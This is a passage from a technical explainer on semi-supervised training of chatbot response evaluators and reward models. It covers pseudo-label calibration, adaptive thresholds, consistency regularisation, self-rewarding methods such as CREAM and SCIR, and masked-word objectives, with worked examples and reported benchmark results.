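With more classes, a pseudo-label can also be wrong in more ways. In *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested a self-training method on bird photographs and found that its pseudo-labels became much less accurate as the number of species rose from 10 to 200. Self-training is therefore probably easier with two or three classes of reply than with fine-grained ratings.

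### When the teacher is overconfident

If the teacher is poorly calibrated, fewer than 90% of the labels that pass a 90% confidence threshold may be right. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially after training on few labels. According to *When Confidence Fails* (2025), which studies the labelling of image regions, threshold methods accepted many more false labels as the number of human labels shrank.

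Calibration is measurable only with human labels. Suppose people label 200 replies from a new domain, and a developer groups them by the teacher's confidence (the numbers are invented):

| Teacher's confidence | Replies | Mean confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Below 0.7 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

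(100 × 0.14 + 60 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.125.

For self-training, the top row matters more than the average. A developer who trusted the teacher's probabilities would expect 4% of the labels with confidence above 0.9 to be wrong, but 18% are. Liu and colleagues use a measure that covers only this region. It is the difference between the threshold and the share of labels above it that are correct, which is 0.08 here. This slightly understates overconfidence, because the mean confidence of those labels is higher than the threshold.

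The standard corrections adjust the teacher's probabilities after training. Temperature scaling divides the raw outputs z by a number T before they become probabilities:

q(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

The developer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the human labels. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, reply A's 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.78, 0.14 and 0.08, so A still passes the 70% threshold but not the 90% one. Platt scaling instead fits a sigmoid that maps the teacher's score to the probability that the teacher is right. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its group, so 0.96 would become 0.82.

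Calibration methods such as temperature scaling have a limited effect on the filter. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how the replies rank by confidence, so it affects the filter in the same way as moving the threshold. With three classes, the ranking can change a little. Calibration helps a developer choose the threshold for a desired accuracy and brings the probabilities in soft labels closer to the evaluator's actual accuracy, but it cannot separate a wrong label from a correct one given with equal confidence.

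The human labels also have to come from the domain where the teacher will be used, because a teacher that is well calibrated on everyday chat may be poorly calibrated on conversations about politics or science. A small number of labels gives only a rough estimate. With 100 replies in the top group, the 95% margin of error around 0.82 is about 8 percentage points.

The accuracy of the first labels matters because training often fails to correct the wrong ones. In a small experiment with artificial data, *Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) found that after the early iterations, self-training corrected only a few of its wrong pseudo-labels.

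### Thresholds that adapt

A fixed threshold requires the same confidence for every class, even if one class is much harder for the teacher. FixMatch, an influential image classification method from 2020, uses a threshold of 95% for all classes. Early in training, few examples pass, and most of those come from the easy classes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, lower the threshold for classes that the model has not yet learned well. They avoid measuring each class's accuracy, which would use up scarce human labels, and count predictions instead. If n(c) is the number of unlabelled examples that the model assigns to class c with a confidence above the fixed threshold τ, the simplest version sets

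threshold(c) = τ × n(c) / (largest n of any class).

Suppose at τ = 0.95 a teacher confidently labels 10,000 replies as random, 8,000 as relevant and 2,000 as adversarial. The thresholds become 0.95, 0.76 and 0.19. With three classes, the highest probability is always at least a third, so a threshold of 0.19 accepts every reply that the teacher labels adversarial. The version of the formula that worked best in their experiments lowers the adversarial threshold to 0.11. They also found that a minimum threshold of 0.5 improved results slightly, and an evaluator with three classes would need a minimum like this.

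At the start of training, a network may put most examples into one class by accident, which would distort the counts. FlexMatch therefore has a warm-up in which all thresholds start near zero and rise together. It replaces the largest class's n in the formula with the number of examples that have never passed the threshold, for as long as that number is larger.

The gains were large when there were few labels. With four labelled images for each of 100 classes, the error rate was 39.9%, compared with 46.4% for FixMatch. On a ten-class set with 40 labels in total, it was 5.0%, compared with 7.5% for FixMatch, but with 4,000 labels the two methods had nearly the same error rate.

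FlexMatch did much worse than FixMatch on photographs of house numbers, with an error rate of 6.7% compared with 2.0% when both had 1,000 labels. The probable explanation, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that some digits are rarer than others in this dataset. A rare digit never gets as many confident predictions as a common one, so its threshold stays low even after the model has learned it, and the model keeps training on wrong pseudo-labels.

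The same could easily happen with chatbot responses. If most of a modern chatbot's replies are good, the classes of bad replies are rare, and a rule based on counts would treat them as poorly learned. Artificial replies give developers some control over this, since they can produce more for any class that has too few examples.

Later methods set the threshold in other ways or do without one. *Dual Cross-image Semantic Consistency with Self-aware Pseudo Labeling* (2025) sets the threshold according to the model's progress, whereas the earlier methods it describes raise the threshold on a preset schedule. *Feedback-Driven Pseudo-Label Reliability Assessment* (2025) trains networks with several thresholds in parallel and keeps the threshold that performs best. *SoftMatch* (2023) has no threshold and gives less confident labels less weight in the loss. Wang and colleagues also use no threshold.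 They train the model to give similar internal vectors to examples with the same pseudo-label, which makes a few wrong labels less harmful.

Liu and colleagues also use the variance of the losing classes' probabilities. Their method treats a prediction of (0.76, 0.12, 0.12) as more reliable than (0.76, 0.21, 0.03), in which one losing class is much more likely than the other. A confidence threshold cannot distinguish the two, because their highest probability is the same. The variance measure could help a three-class teacher like *MDD-Eval*'s, but it is useless for a two-class labeller such as DEB, because a single losing probability has no variance.

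All these experiments used images, so they are only indirect evidence about dialogue. Images of objects usually have one correct label, but a reply may not.

### The hard cases

Every confidence threshold removes the examples with the teacher's least confident predictions, and many of these are the most useful for training a student. In a new domain, a teacher is likely to give adversarial replies middling probabilities, so the filter discards them. The remaining examples are skewed towards obvious cases. Balancing the classes does not change this, because it equalises the number of replies in each class without making the adversarial ones harder.

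Lower thresholds and weights bring some hard cases back, but with the teacher's labels, which are least reliable on those cases. For the shuffled reply D, the teacher's probabilities for relevant and adversarial are almost equal, so neither a hard nor a soft label from the teacher would teach the student much about word order. To get a useful label for such a reply, a developer has to ask a person or use the fact that a program shuffled it.

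## Consistency regularisation

Consistency regularisation penalises the student for giving different predictions on a reply and on a slightly altered copy of it, such as a close paraphrase. A developer can often be sure that the two deserve the same score, even when the reply is unfamiliar and the teacher may score it wrongly. The penalty needs no human label, because it depends only on the difference between the student's two predictions.

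### The student's loss in *MDD-Eval*

The student in *MDD-Eval* minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_CE + L_KL + L_MLM.

The cross-entropy L_CE fits the student to the teacher's soft labels, L_KL is the consistency penalty, and L_MLM trains the student to predict hidden words in the text. Zhang and colleagues add the three terms without weights, so no setting controls the strength of the consistency penalty relative to the cross-entropy.

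To compute L_KL, the student scores a reply and then a noised copy of it in the same context. Here are invented predictions:

| Reply | Relevant | Adversarial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Noised copy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The KL divergence is

0.80 ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.230 − 0.104 − 0.035 ≈ 0.09.

If the student instead gave the copy 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, reversing its verdict, the penalty would be 0.84.

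Noise also lets a model learn from labels that match its own predictions. In *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, He, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained an English–German translation model on 100,000 human-translated sentences, had it translate 3.8 million more, trained it on its own translations and then trained it again on the human ones. Without noise, the BLEU score rose only from 15.6 to 16.3. It reached 17.5 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and 19.3 when they also added noise to the input sentences.

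### From light noise to heavy alteration

In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) trace consistency regularisation to *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (Bachman, Alsharif and Precup, 2014). That paper used two simple kinds of noise, dropout and small random numbers. The Π-Model, an early image classifier of this kind, made two lightly and randomly altered versions of each image and minimised the squared difference between its predictions for them.

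*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) switched to heavier alterations. Its method, UDA, paraphrases text by back-translation. UDA treats the prediction on the original as a fixed target, so training moves only the prediction on the altered copy. With a fixed target, cross-entropy and KL divergence have the same gradient, because they differ only by the target's entropy. UDA can also skip examples the model is unsure about.

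These are UDA's error rates on two kinds of review. The film reviews are positive or negative, and the Yelp reviews have one to five stars:

| Starting model | Film reviews, 20 labels: without UDA | With UDA | Yelp, 2,500 labels: without UDA | With UDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 43.3% | 25.2% | 50.8% | 41.4% |
| BERT-large | 11.7% | 4.8% | 38.9% | 33.5% |
| BERT-large, trained further on unlabelled reviews | 6.5% | 4.2% | 32.4% | 32.1% |

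UDA added less when the starting model was better. On star ratings, the task most like scoring a chatbot's response from 1 to 5, the gain almost disappeared once BERT had trained on unlabelled reviews. UDA and this training use the same unlabelled text, so each may partly replace the other.

Noisy Student, a 2019 image classification method, added heavy image distortion to teacher–student training. The teacher labels clean images, and the student has to reproduce those labels on distorted ones, so it learns consistency without a separate penalty.

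FixMatch merges the two ideas in a single model:

1. Alter an unlabelled image lightly, by shifting it a little and sometimes flipping it.
2. Predict its class. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, use that class as a hard label.
3. Distort the same image heavily, for instance by cutting out a square, and train the model to predict the label from the distorted version.

If an evaluator did the same with chatbot replies, it might give "Start your timer, here we go" a 0.96 probability of being relevant, so the hard label would be "relevant". If it gave a loose paraphrase of that reply a probability of only 0.60, the loss would be −ln 0.60, or about 0.51.

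Sohn and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. These are the error rates:

| Method | Alteration of the image the model learns from | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | None | 49.8% | 16.1% |
| Π-Model | Light | 54.3% | 14.0% |
| UDA | Heavy | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| FixMatch | Heavy | 5.1% | 4.3% |

The methods also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of heavy alteration. But with 250 labels the gap is very large, and neither pseudo-labels nor light consistency got much more than half the images right.

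### Which alterations leave a reply's quality unchanged?

Xie and colleagues explain such gains with a graph. Each example is a point, and a line joins two examples if an alteration can turn one into the other. A single human label then settles the class of every example connected to it. If the examples form separate groups, and P_i is the probability that a labelled example comes from group i, the probability that m labels leave a new example's group unlabelled is

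Σ P_i (1 − P_i)^m.

With 100 labels and 100 groups of equal size, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If more varied alterations merge the groups into 20, it falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The argument assumes that no alteration changes the correct label. If one does, it joins a good reply to a bad one, and the label spreads to the wrong group. Here is what some alterations do to replies in the push-up conversation, where the speaker has just boasted of 30 a minute:

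| Alteration | Before | After | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Start your timer, here we go. | Set your timer, off we go. | Same |
| Drop a filler word | Well, start your timer. | Start your timer. | Same |
| Drop "not" | That is not impossible, watch me. | That is impossible, watch me. | Worse |
| Drop a key noun | Start your timer, here we go. | Start your, here we go. | Worse |
| Change a number | I always do 30. | I always do 3. | Worse |
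| Shuffle nearby words | Start your timer, here we go. | Timer start your here go we. | Worse |

Even a paraphrase is only probably safe, since back-translation sometimes garbles a sentence.

*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) gives the realism of altered inputs as one reason it is safe to require the same prediction for the original and the altered copy. Sohn and colleagues note that their heavily distorted images almost certainly look unlike any natural data, but the distortion still helped. The two views are compatible for images, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a square is cut out of it. But people often rate chatbot replies partly on how natural they sound, so an unnatural copy usually deserves a lower score.

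Text classification also tolerates more changes to the wording. On the Yelp reviews, Xie and colleagues found that replacing words at random cut the error rate from 50.8% to 43.4%, close to the 41.4% achieved with back-translation. A long review usually repeats its verdict, so the verdict is still clear after a few words are lost, but losing as many from a six-word reply could change its meaning.

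Another of their methods would be risky for dialogue. To classify texts by topic, they replaced words with low TF-IDF scores, which are mostly words common across texts, and kept the distinctive ones. Replacing a common word like "not" rarely changes a text's topic, but it can turn a good reply into a contradiction.

Which alterations are safe also depends on what the evaluator measures. Shuffling a reply's words may ruin its grammar but not its relevance, so a grammar evaluator should change its score, while a relevance evaluator perhaps should not.

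### A conflict in *MDD-Eval*

Zhang and colleagues took their noise from He and colleagues, who either paraphrased text by back-translation or randomly dropped, blanked out and shuffled words. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which kind of noise they used or how strong it was.

By default, He and colleagues blanked out each word with a probability of 0.2. They took their noise from research on translation without translated examples. In an earlier paper from that research, *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017), Lample, Conneau and colleagues dropped each word with a probability of 0.1 and moved words by at most three places.

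At these strengths, a word has a 28% chance of disappearing (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). A reply containing "not" would lose it in 28% of its noised copies, and a six-word reply would lose at least two words in 54% of them.

If the student trained with this kind of noise, two of its losses would conflict. Zhang and colleagues dropped and shuffled words to produce bad replies, such as "Start your, here we." L_CE trains the student to score such a reply low, provided the teacher recognised it as bad, but L_KL trains it to score the same reply like the good original.

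Suppose the teacher's soft label for the broken reply is (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) and the student's prediction for the original is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). If both losses apply equally often to the broken reply and the original's prediction stays fixed, the sum of the losses is lowest when the student predicts the average of the two distributions, (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). The broken reply would then score 0.45, whereas the teacher's label alone would train the student towards 0.10. This could add to DEB's existing tolerance of scrambled text.

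This conflict is inferred from the method's design rather than measured, and it may well be small. About two thirds of the training replies are labelled adversarial or random, and noise rarely makes a bad reply good. The blanks may also look different enough from dropped words for the student to distinguish noised copies from broken replies. If the noise was paraphrase, the conflict mostly disappears. He and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of noise in translation, where noise changes the input but not the target translation. An evaluator has to judge the input itself, so paraphrase is the safer choice.

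The strength of the noise also matters. He and colleagues tried blanking probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 and found that the results depended heavily on the setting, with intermediate values working best. They knew of no way to choose the probability other than testing on validation data, which for an evaluator requires human labels.

### What consistency cannot correct

A model that makes the same prediction for every reply has a consistency loss of zero. In *MDD-Eval*, the cross-entropy term prevents the student from doing this. If the three classes are equally common, a student that always assigns each a probability of one third has a cross-entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, which it can lower by telling the classes apart.

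A bias that affects both copies equally also incurs no penalty. A student that overrates long replies will overrate a long paraphrase of a long reply by about as much, so the gap between the two scores stays near zero. The penalty can reduce this bias only if the alteration changes the length, for instance by making the paraphrase much shorter.

Smoothing can also spread errors. He and colleagues observed that it corrected wrong predictions surrounded by accurate ones, but the same mechanism made some predictions worse.

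### Swapping the order of two answers

An LLM judge that compares two answers should pick the same one whichever comes first. Swapping the answers is a better alteration than adding noise to the words, because it cannot change which answer is better. In a toy experiment by He and colleagues, a network learned to add two numbers from 250 examples. Self-training reduced its average error from 7.6 to 6.2. Self-training that also swapped the two numbers as noise, which leaves their sum unchanged, reduced it to 4.5.

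LLM judges are sensitive to the order of the answers and to the wording of the instructions. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore run their judge four times, once for each combination of two sets of instructions and two answer orders, and average the probabilities.

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.80 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, so A still wins narrowly. A judge that gives 0.70 to whichever answer comes first would average 0.50, a tie.

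Averaging a judge's predictions over both orders of the responses corrects the output, but the judge itself remains biased towards one position. Training the judge with a penalty on the gap between the two predictions would remove that bias. The penalty would not correct a preference for length, because a judge that always picks the longer answer makes the same choice in either order.

### CREAM: agreement with the previous version

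In a self-rewarding language model, one LLM writes several responses to a prompt, ranks them itself and trains on the resulting preferences. It has to pick a winner even when two responses are equally good, and then trains on that choice as if it were certain. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, soften these labels by checking how far the model's previous version agrees. Each round has five steps:

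1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt.
2. It scores each response y to prompt x by log π_t(y|x) − log π_0(y|x), where π_t is the probability that the current model gives to the response and π_0 is the initial model's. A high score means that training has made the response more likely.
3. The previous version scores the same responses in the same way, which gives a second ranking. (In the first round, the initial model ranks them by plain log-probability.)
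4. The Kendall correlation τ of the two rankings is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total of ten pairs. The average of (τ + 1)/2 over all prompts is the consistency rate C.
5. The model trains on its best and worst response to each prompt by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one.

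The loss in the last step is

C × (DPO loss with the best response preferred) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the worst response preferred).

If the two versions order eight of the ten pairs the same way, τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the average τ is also 0.6, C is 0.8, and the model learns to prefer its best response with a probability of 0.8 instead of 1. At C = 0.5 it would learn no preference, and below that it would learn to prefer the response it had ranked worst. In ordinary self-rewarding training of Llama-3, C was 0.39 between one pair of successive versions and 0.46 between the next. With CREAM it was 0.73 and 0.92.

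C is an average over the whole round, so it softens every preference equally, whether or not the two versions agree on that pair.

Wang and colleagues started from about 3,400 human-written examples and tested two models of about 7 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies on five benchmarks of science, common sense and mathematics:

| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2% | 49.4% |
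| Self-rewarding, two rounds | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| The same, labels softened by a hand-picked constant | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| CREAM, two rounds | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| External reward model, two rounds | 82.1% | 59.4% |

On Llama-2, CREAM prevented a collapse but improved little on the starting point. Most of the benefit came from softening the labels, since softening them by a constant worked nearly as well as using the measured consistency rate. Measuring consistency mattered more on Llama-3. On Llama-2, where the model's own judgement was weak, the external reward model did far better, though it also used the benchmarks' correct answers.

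Using an external reward model instead of the previous version in the consistency check also raised Llama-2's average after one round from 48.8% to 50.2%, though Llama-3's hardly changed. Successive versions of a model share most of their training and probably many of their mistakes. CREAM ranked responses more accurately than ordinary self-rewarding did, but its accuracy was at most about 70%, even though its consistency rate reached 0.92.

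### Agreement between two rewards in one model

A self-rewarding model contains two evaluators. One is the LLM acting as a judge, which is prompted to pick the better of two responses. The other is the implicit reward, which CREAM also uses and which measures the change in a response's probability. Zhou and colleagues found that in ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the two evaluators disagreed on about half of all pairs, as random guessing would.

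Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains the two to agree:

1. The model writes four responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and the researchers pick two at random as an unlabelled pair.
2. The implicit reward gives a probability P that the first response is better. The judge gives its own probability Q, averaged over the four prompts described above.
3. If one of them is more than 70% sure of either response, its prediction becomes a fixed target for the other.
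4. If both pick the same winner, the model also trains on the pair by DPO.

The two evaluators repeat their predictions at every training step, so the labels change as the model does. When P is the target, the consistency loss is

KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q),

where H is entropy. When Q is the target, the roles are reversed. Zhou and colleagues added the entropy term because two evaluators that always answered 0.5 would agree perfectly and be useless.

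The entropy term cancels part of the KL divergence, leaving −Σ Q log P, which is lowest when Q assigns a probability of 1 to the response that P favours. Even if the implicit reward assigns a response a probability of only 85%, the loss therefore pushes the judge towards complete certainty. This is much like training on a hard label and carries the same risk of overconfidence.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The figures are win rates adjusted for response length, before training and after three rounds:

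| Method | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 10.7% → 10.7% | 23.5% → 24.0% |
| External reward model | 10.2% → 15.9% | Not tested |
| SCIR | 10.8% → 24.9% | 22.1% → 35.0% |

Not all of the large gains come from consistency training. Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round on Mistral-7B, removing one part of the method at a time. The full method raised the win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%. The win rate still reached 22.7% without the consistency loss, 22.4% without DPO on the agreed pairs, and 23.8% with a single judge prompt. The model had already been through two rounds of consistency training, so the experiment may understate the effect of that training.

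They also tested the evaluators on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners. The judge in ordinary self-rewarding picked the winner about 50% of the time on Mistral-7B and about 60% on the Instruct model. Pairs on which the judge and the implicit reward agreed had more accurate labels than either gave alone.

On the Instruct model, the accuracy of agreed labels rose from round to round with SCIR and fell with ordinary self-rewarding. Training the two evaluators to agree therefore did not make their agreement less informative there, as it could have if they had come to share the same errors. These accuracies exclude pairs without a valid label, so the methods may not have been compared on exactly the same pairs. Like CREAM's results, these come from models far weaker than the LLM judges of 2026.

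The two evaluators shared a bias towards long responses, which agreement did not remove. Zhou and colleagues had to subtract a separate length penalty from the rewards. Without it, the adjusted win rate in the third round was 23.4% instead of 24.9%. Even with the penalty, Mistral-7B's average response doubled in length over the three rounds.

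## The masked-language-model objective

The last term in the *MDD-Eval* student's loss, L_MLM, measures how well the student predicts words hidden from the context and the response. It needs no labels, not even the teacher's. Zhang and colleagues added it to help the student adapt to kinds of conversation the teacher had not seen.

### Predicting hidden words

The full push-up conversation with the reply "Start your timer, here we go" has 40 words. Models usually hide about 15% of a text, which is six words here. These are invented probabilities that a model might give to the correct words:

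| Blank | Hidden word | Probability | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a piece … cake | of | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 30 push-ups a … | minute | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| I … that's impossible | think | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| You mean 30 … | push-ups | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Start your … | timer | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| here we … | go | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The loss for this text is the average, 0.47. In general, if M is the set of hidden positions, wᵢ is the word at position i and x̃ is the text with the blanks in it,

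L_MLM = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(wᵢ | x̃), summed over the positions i in M.

The student has one encoder, RoBERTa, with two output layers. One layer predicts the hidden words, and the other predicts the reply's class. Both losses update the encoder, so learning to predict hidden words can change the scores. The student doesn't use the word-predicting layer when it scores a reply.

Word prediction may have dominated the student's training because the losses are unweighted. After DEB's training on Reddit, its average loss per hidden word was about 2.7, while a three-class classifier that gives each class equal probability has a loss of 1.10. A larger loss does not always change the encoder more, but the difference is a reason to test other weights.

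### What the blanks can and cannot teach

To predict the masked word "timer", a model has to connect the reply with the boast about 30 push-ups a minute, several turns earlier. Predicting masked words in conversations about football teaches it which words appear near "offside" and how fans respond to a complaint about the referee. An evaluator trained on everyday chat may have learned little about either.

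But the loss carries no information about which reply is better. If the reply is "Start your oven, here we go", training hides "oven" and makes the model more likely to predict it. L_MLM is the same whether the reply is labelled adversarial or relevant. It mostly trains the *MDD-Eval* student to predict words in bad replies, some of which have their words shuffled. Only the classification loss trains the student to score these replies low.

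Sai and colleagues tested DEB at several stages of its training. Before training on Reddit conversations, it separated relevant replies from random ones with 73% accuracy and from adversarial ones with 58% (chance is 50%). After that training, its accuracy was 84% and 60%. The larger gain, on random replies, may not come from word prediction, because the Reddit stage also trained DEB to tell real replies from random ones.

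### Before fine-tuning or during self-training

DEB used the masked-language-model objective in pretraining, before fine-tuning. Sai and colleagues extracted 727 million pairs of a context and its real reply from Reddit comments from 2005 to 2019, and used 654 million of them for training. (The *MDD-Eval* paper gives the total as both 727 million and 767 million, but DEB's own paper supports the lower figure.) They added an equal number of random replies and trained a BERT model with 110 million parameters to predict masked words and to tell real replies from random ones. This took four days on one of Google's AI chips. They then fine-tuned the model on DailyDialog++ for a single pass, without word prediction.

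Both stages improved DEB's agreement with human ratings. On 500 rated chatbot responses, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, compared with 0.30 without Reddit and 0.34 without DailyDialog++. Even with pretraining, DEB separated suitable replies from random ones with only 63% accuracy on conversations about films.

Zhang and colleagues found that DEB's average correlation across six kinds of conversation was about 0.04 higher than their teacher's. They describe the Reddit training as the only difference between the two models, but DEB was also trained to recognise random replies on Reddit. It also started from BERT, while the teacher started from the larger RoBERTa. DEB's lead over a larger model still suggests that the Reddit training helped.

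*MDD-Eval* includes word prediction in self-training, using the same pairs the teacher labelled. Adding it to the cross-entropy loss raised the average correlation by 0.024. This approach needs far less text than DEB's and continues to train the encoder on the new conversations while it learns to classify. Pretraining lets developers use natural conversations without the broken replies and reuse the model for many evaluators, but later fine-tuning can overwrite some of what the model learned. Zhang and colleagues expected this to happen if they fine-tuned DEB on mixed conversations, but did not test it.

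### Continued pretraining against self-training

If word prediction makes good use of unlabelled text, a developer might not need pseudo-labels. In *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* (2023), Shi, Tonolini and colleagues compared continued pretraining with self-training on five text classification tasks. For continued pretraining, they trained RoBERTa-base to predict hidden words in the task's own texts and then fine-tuned it on the human labels. They tested five methods that they class as self-training, including FixMatch and FlexMatch, and used back-translation to alter the texts.

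These are results with the smaller of two sets of human labels. The scores are macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the classes, and each is a mean of five runs:

| Task | Human labels | Labels only | Best self-training method | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 20 | 83.3 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 40 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| News topics | 40 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
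| Amazon ratings, five levels | 250 | 53.1 | 56.6 | 58.4 |
| Question topics | 500 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

The table makes self-training look better than it would be in practice, because the best method varies by task and a developer would not know it in advance. On SST-2, the other four methods scored between 37 and 43, far below a model trained on the 40 labels alone. Continued pretraining was more dependable. It did best on the Amazon ratings and the question topics, though it was slightly harmful on news topics and well behind on IMDB.

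Self-training was most fragile when labels were very scarce. With four labelled IMDB reviews, FlexMatch scored 57 with 10 unlabelled reviews but 33 with 500. A model that puts everything in one of two balanced classes also scores 33. Shi and colleagues suggest that wrong pseudo-labels accumulated.

They also took the labels from one set of film reviews and the unlabelled text from the other, the target. FlexMatch and a similar method, AdaMatch, again fell to about 33, whereas continued pretraining did about as well as it had without the change of domain. In *MDD-Eval*, pseudo-labels from a teacher trained on everyday chat did improve a student for other conversations, but that teacher had far more labels than the 100 or 200 reviews here, and it labelled the new data once, before the student's training began. FlexMatch and AdaMatch keep relabelling the data with the model they are training,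 so early mistakes can lead to more mistakes.

A developer can also combine continued pretraining with self-training. Shi and colleagues cite *Task-adaptive Pre-training and Self-training are Complementary for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) as evidence that self-training can work better when it starts from a model with continued pretraining. The benefit is not guaranteed, since UDA made only a tiny gain over such a model on the Yelp star ratings. None of these experiments involved scoring chatbot responses, and Shi and colleagues used roughly balanced classes throughout.

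### Word prediction as the score

Some evaluators use the word-prediction loss itself as the score. According to Dey and Desarkar (2023), in *Dial-M*, earlier evaluators such as USR used it as a stand-in for fluency or likability. Their own evaluator, Dial-M, uses it to score the whole response, and needs neither human ratings nor bad replies for training:

1. Train RoBERTa-base to predict hidden words in four collections of human conversations, first random words and then keywords.
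2. Find the keywords in the response to be scored.
3. Hide one keyword at a time and compute the loss for predicting it from the context, the rest of the response and any background facts.
4. Average the losses. A lower score means a better response.

This works to some extent because Dial-M is trained only on replies that people actually gave, so a low loss means the keywords are typical of human replies in that context. The *MDD-Eval* student's word-prediction loss would be harder to use this way, because the student is also trained on bad replies.

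Dial-M's Spearman correlation with human ratings was −0.46 on knowledge-based chat and −0.49 on chat between speakers with assigned personas (negative because lower scores are better). USR's correlation was 0.42 on both. When Dey and Desarkar masked random words instead of keywords during training, Dial-M's correlations weakened to −0.32 and −0.35.

This objective's weakness is that predictable replies are not always good. In a conversation about ice cream, Dial-M gave its best score, 0.10 (lower is better), to a reply about getting up early and eating ice cream, which people rated 4 out of 5. A reply that people rated 5 got a slightly worse score, 0.14. "Early" is easy to guess after "I get up", whatever the conversation is about. Dey and Desarkar found that short, generic replies generally score too well for this reason.

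A developer can train a model to predict a masked word that expresses a judgement. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) gives a model a prompt and two responses, followed by a sentence stating which response is better, with the number of that response masked. The loss has the same form as L_MLM, but the learning is supervised because the correct number comes from a preference label. Pan's models, with 400 million parameters, chose the better response in 86% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 91% for a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The comparison is not exact, because Pan's models see both responses at once and there is a separate model for each domain. Pan's models did worst on chat, at 79%, but training on a set of conversations raised this to 84%.

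*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) also scores responses by what a model can infer and generate, without asking it to judge them directly. It reports that this works well with models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are poor at judging responses but relatively good at generating text.

### Generative models: keeping the next-word loss

Most reward models and LLM judges of 2026 are built on generative models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it. For a response y to a prompt x, the corresponding loss is

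−Σ log π(yₜ | x, words before yₜ),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each word. To make a reward model, developers usually replace the word-predicting layer with a new layer that outputs a score r. The new layer starts with random values, and training it can distort what the rest of the network has learned.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep both layers. If people preferred response y₁ to y₂, the loss is

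(1 − α) × [−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))] + α × L_text.

The first part of the loss falls when the preferred response gets the higher score, and L_text falls as the model becomes more likely to generate that response. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.01, so the text loss has a small weight, unlike in *MDD-Eval*.

They derive the text loss from a worst case, in which another model searches for responses that the reward model overrates. For a given reward model, the search has a known solution,

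π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the original language model and β limits how far the search can move away from it. Substituting π* into the training problem produces the text loss. In practice, however, they replace π* with the separate word-predicting layer, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

These are the accuracies of a model with 2 billion parameters at picking the preferred response, without and with the text loss. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain kinds of prompts and responses that differ from the training data:

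| Training pairs | Same source as training | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.1% → 69.0% | 65.1% → 71.9% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| 40,000 | 68.8% → 71.5% | 70.3% → 78.7% | 69.1% → 73.0% |
| 400,000 | 72.1% → 73.2% | 73.4% → 79.8% | 71.2% → 73.4% |

The text loss helped in every case, most of all on HHH-Alignment. With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training did worse there than training only the new layer (68.8%), which supports the idea that ordinary training distorts useful features.

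This loss differs from L_MLM in two ways. It uses only preferred responses, so it carries information about which reply is better. It also adds no new text, so it can preserve the model's existing language ability but cannot adapt the model to a new domain.

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) independently tested the method on two Llama models in *GRAM*. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 74.1% to 77.4% but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's from 72.8% to 71.2%.

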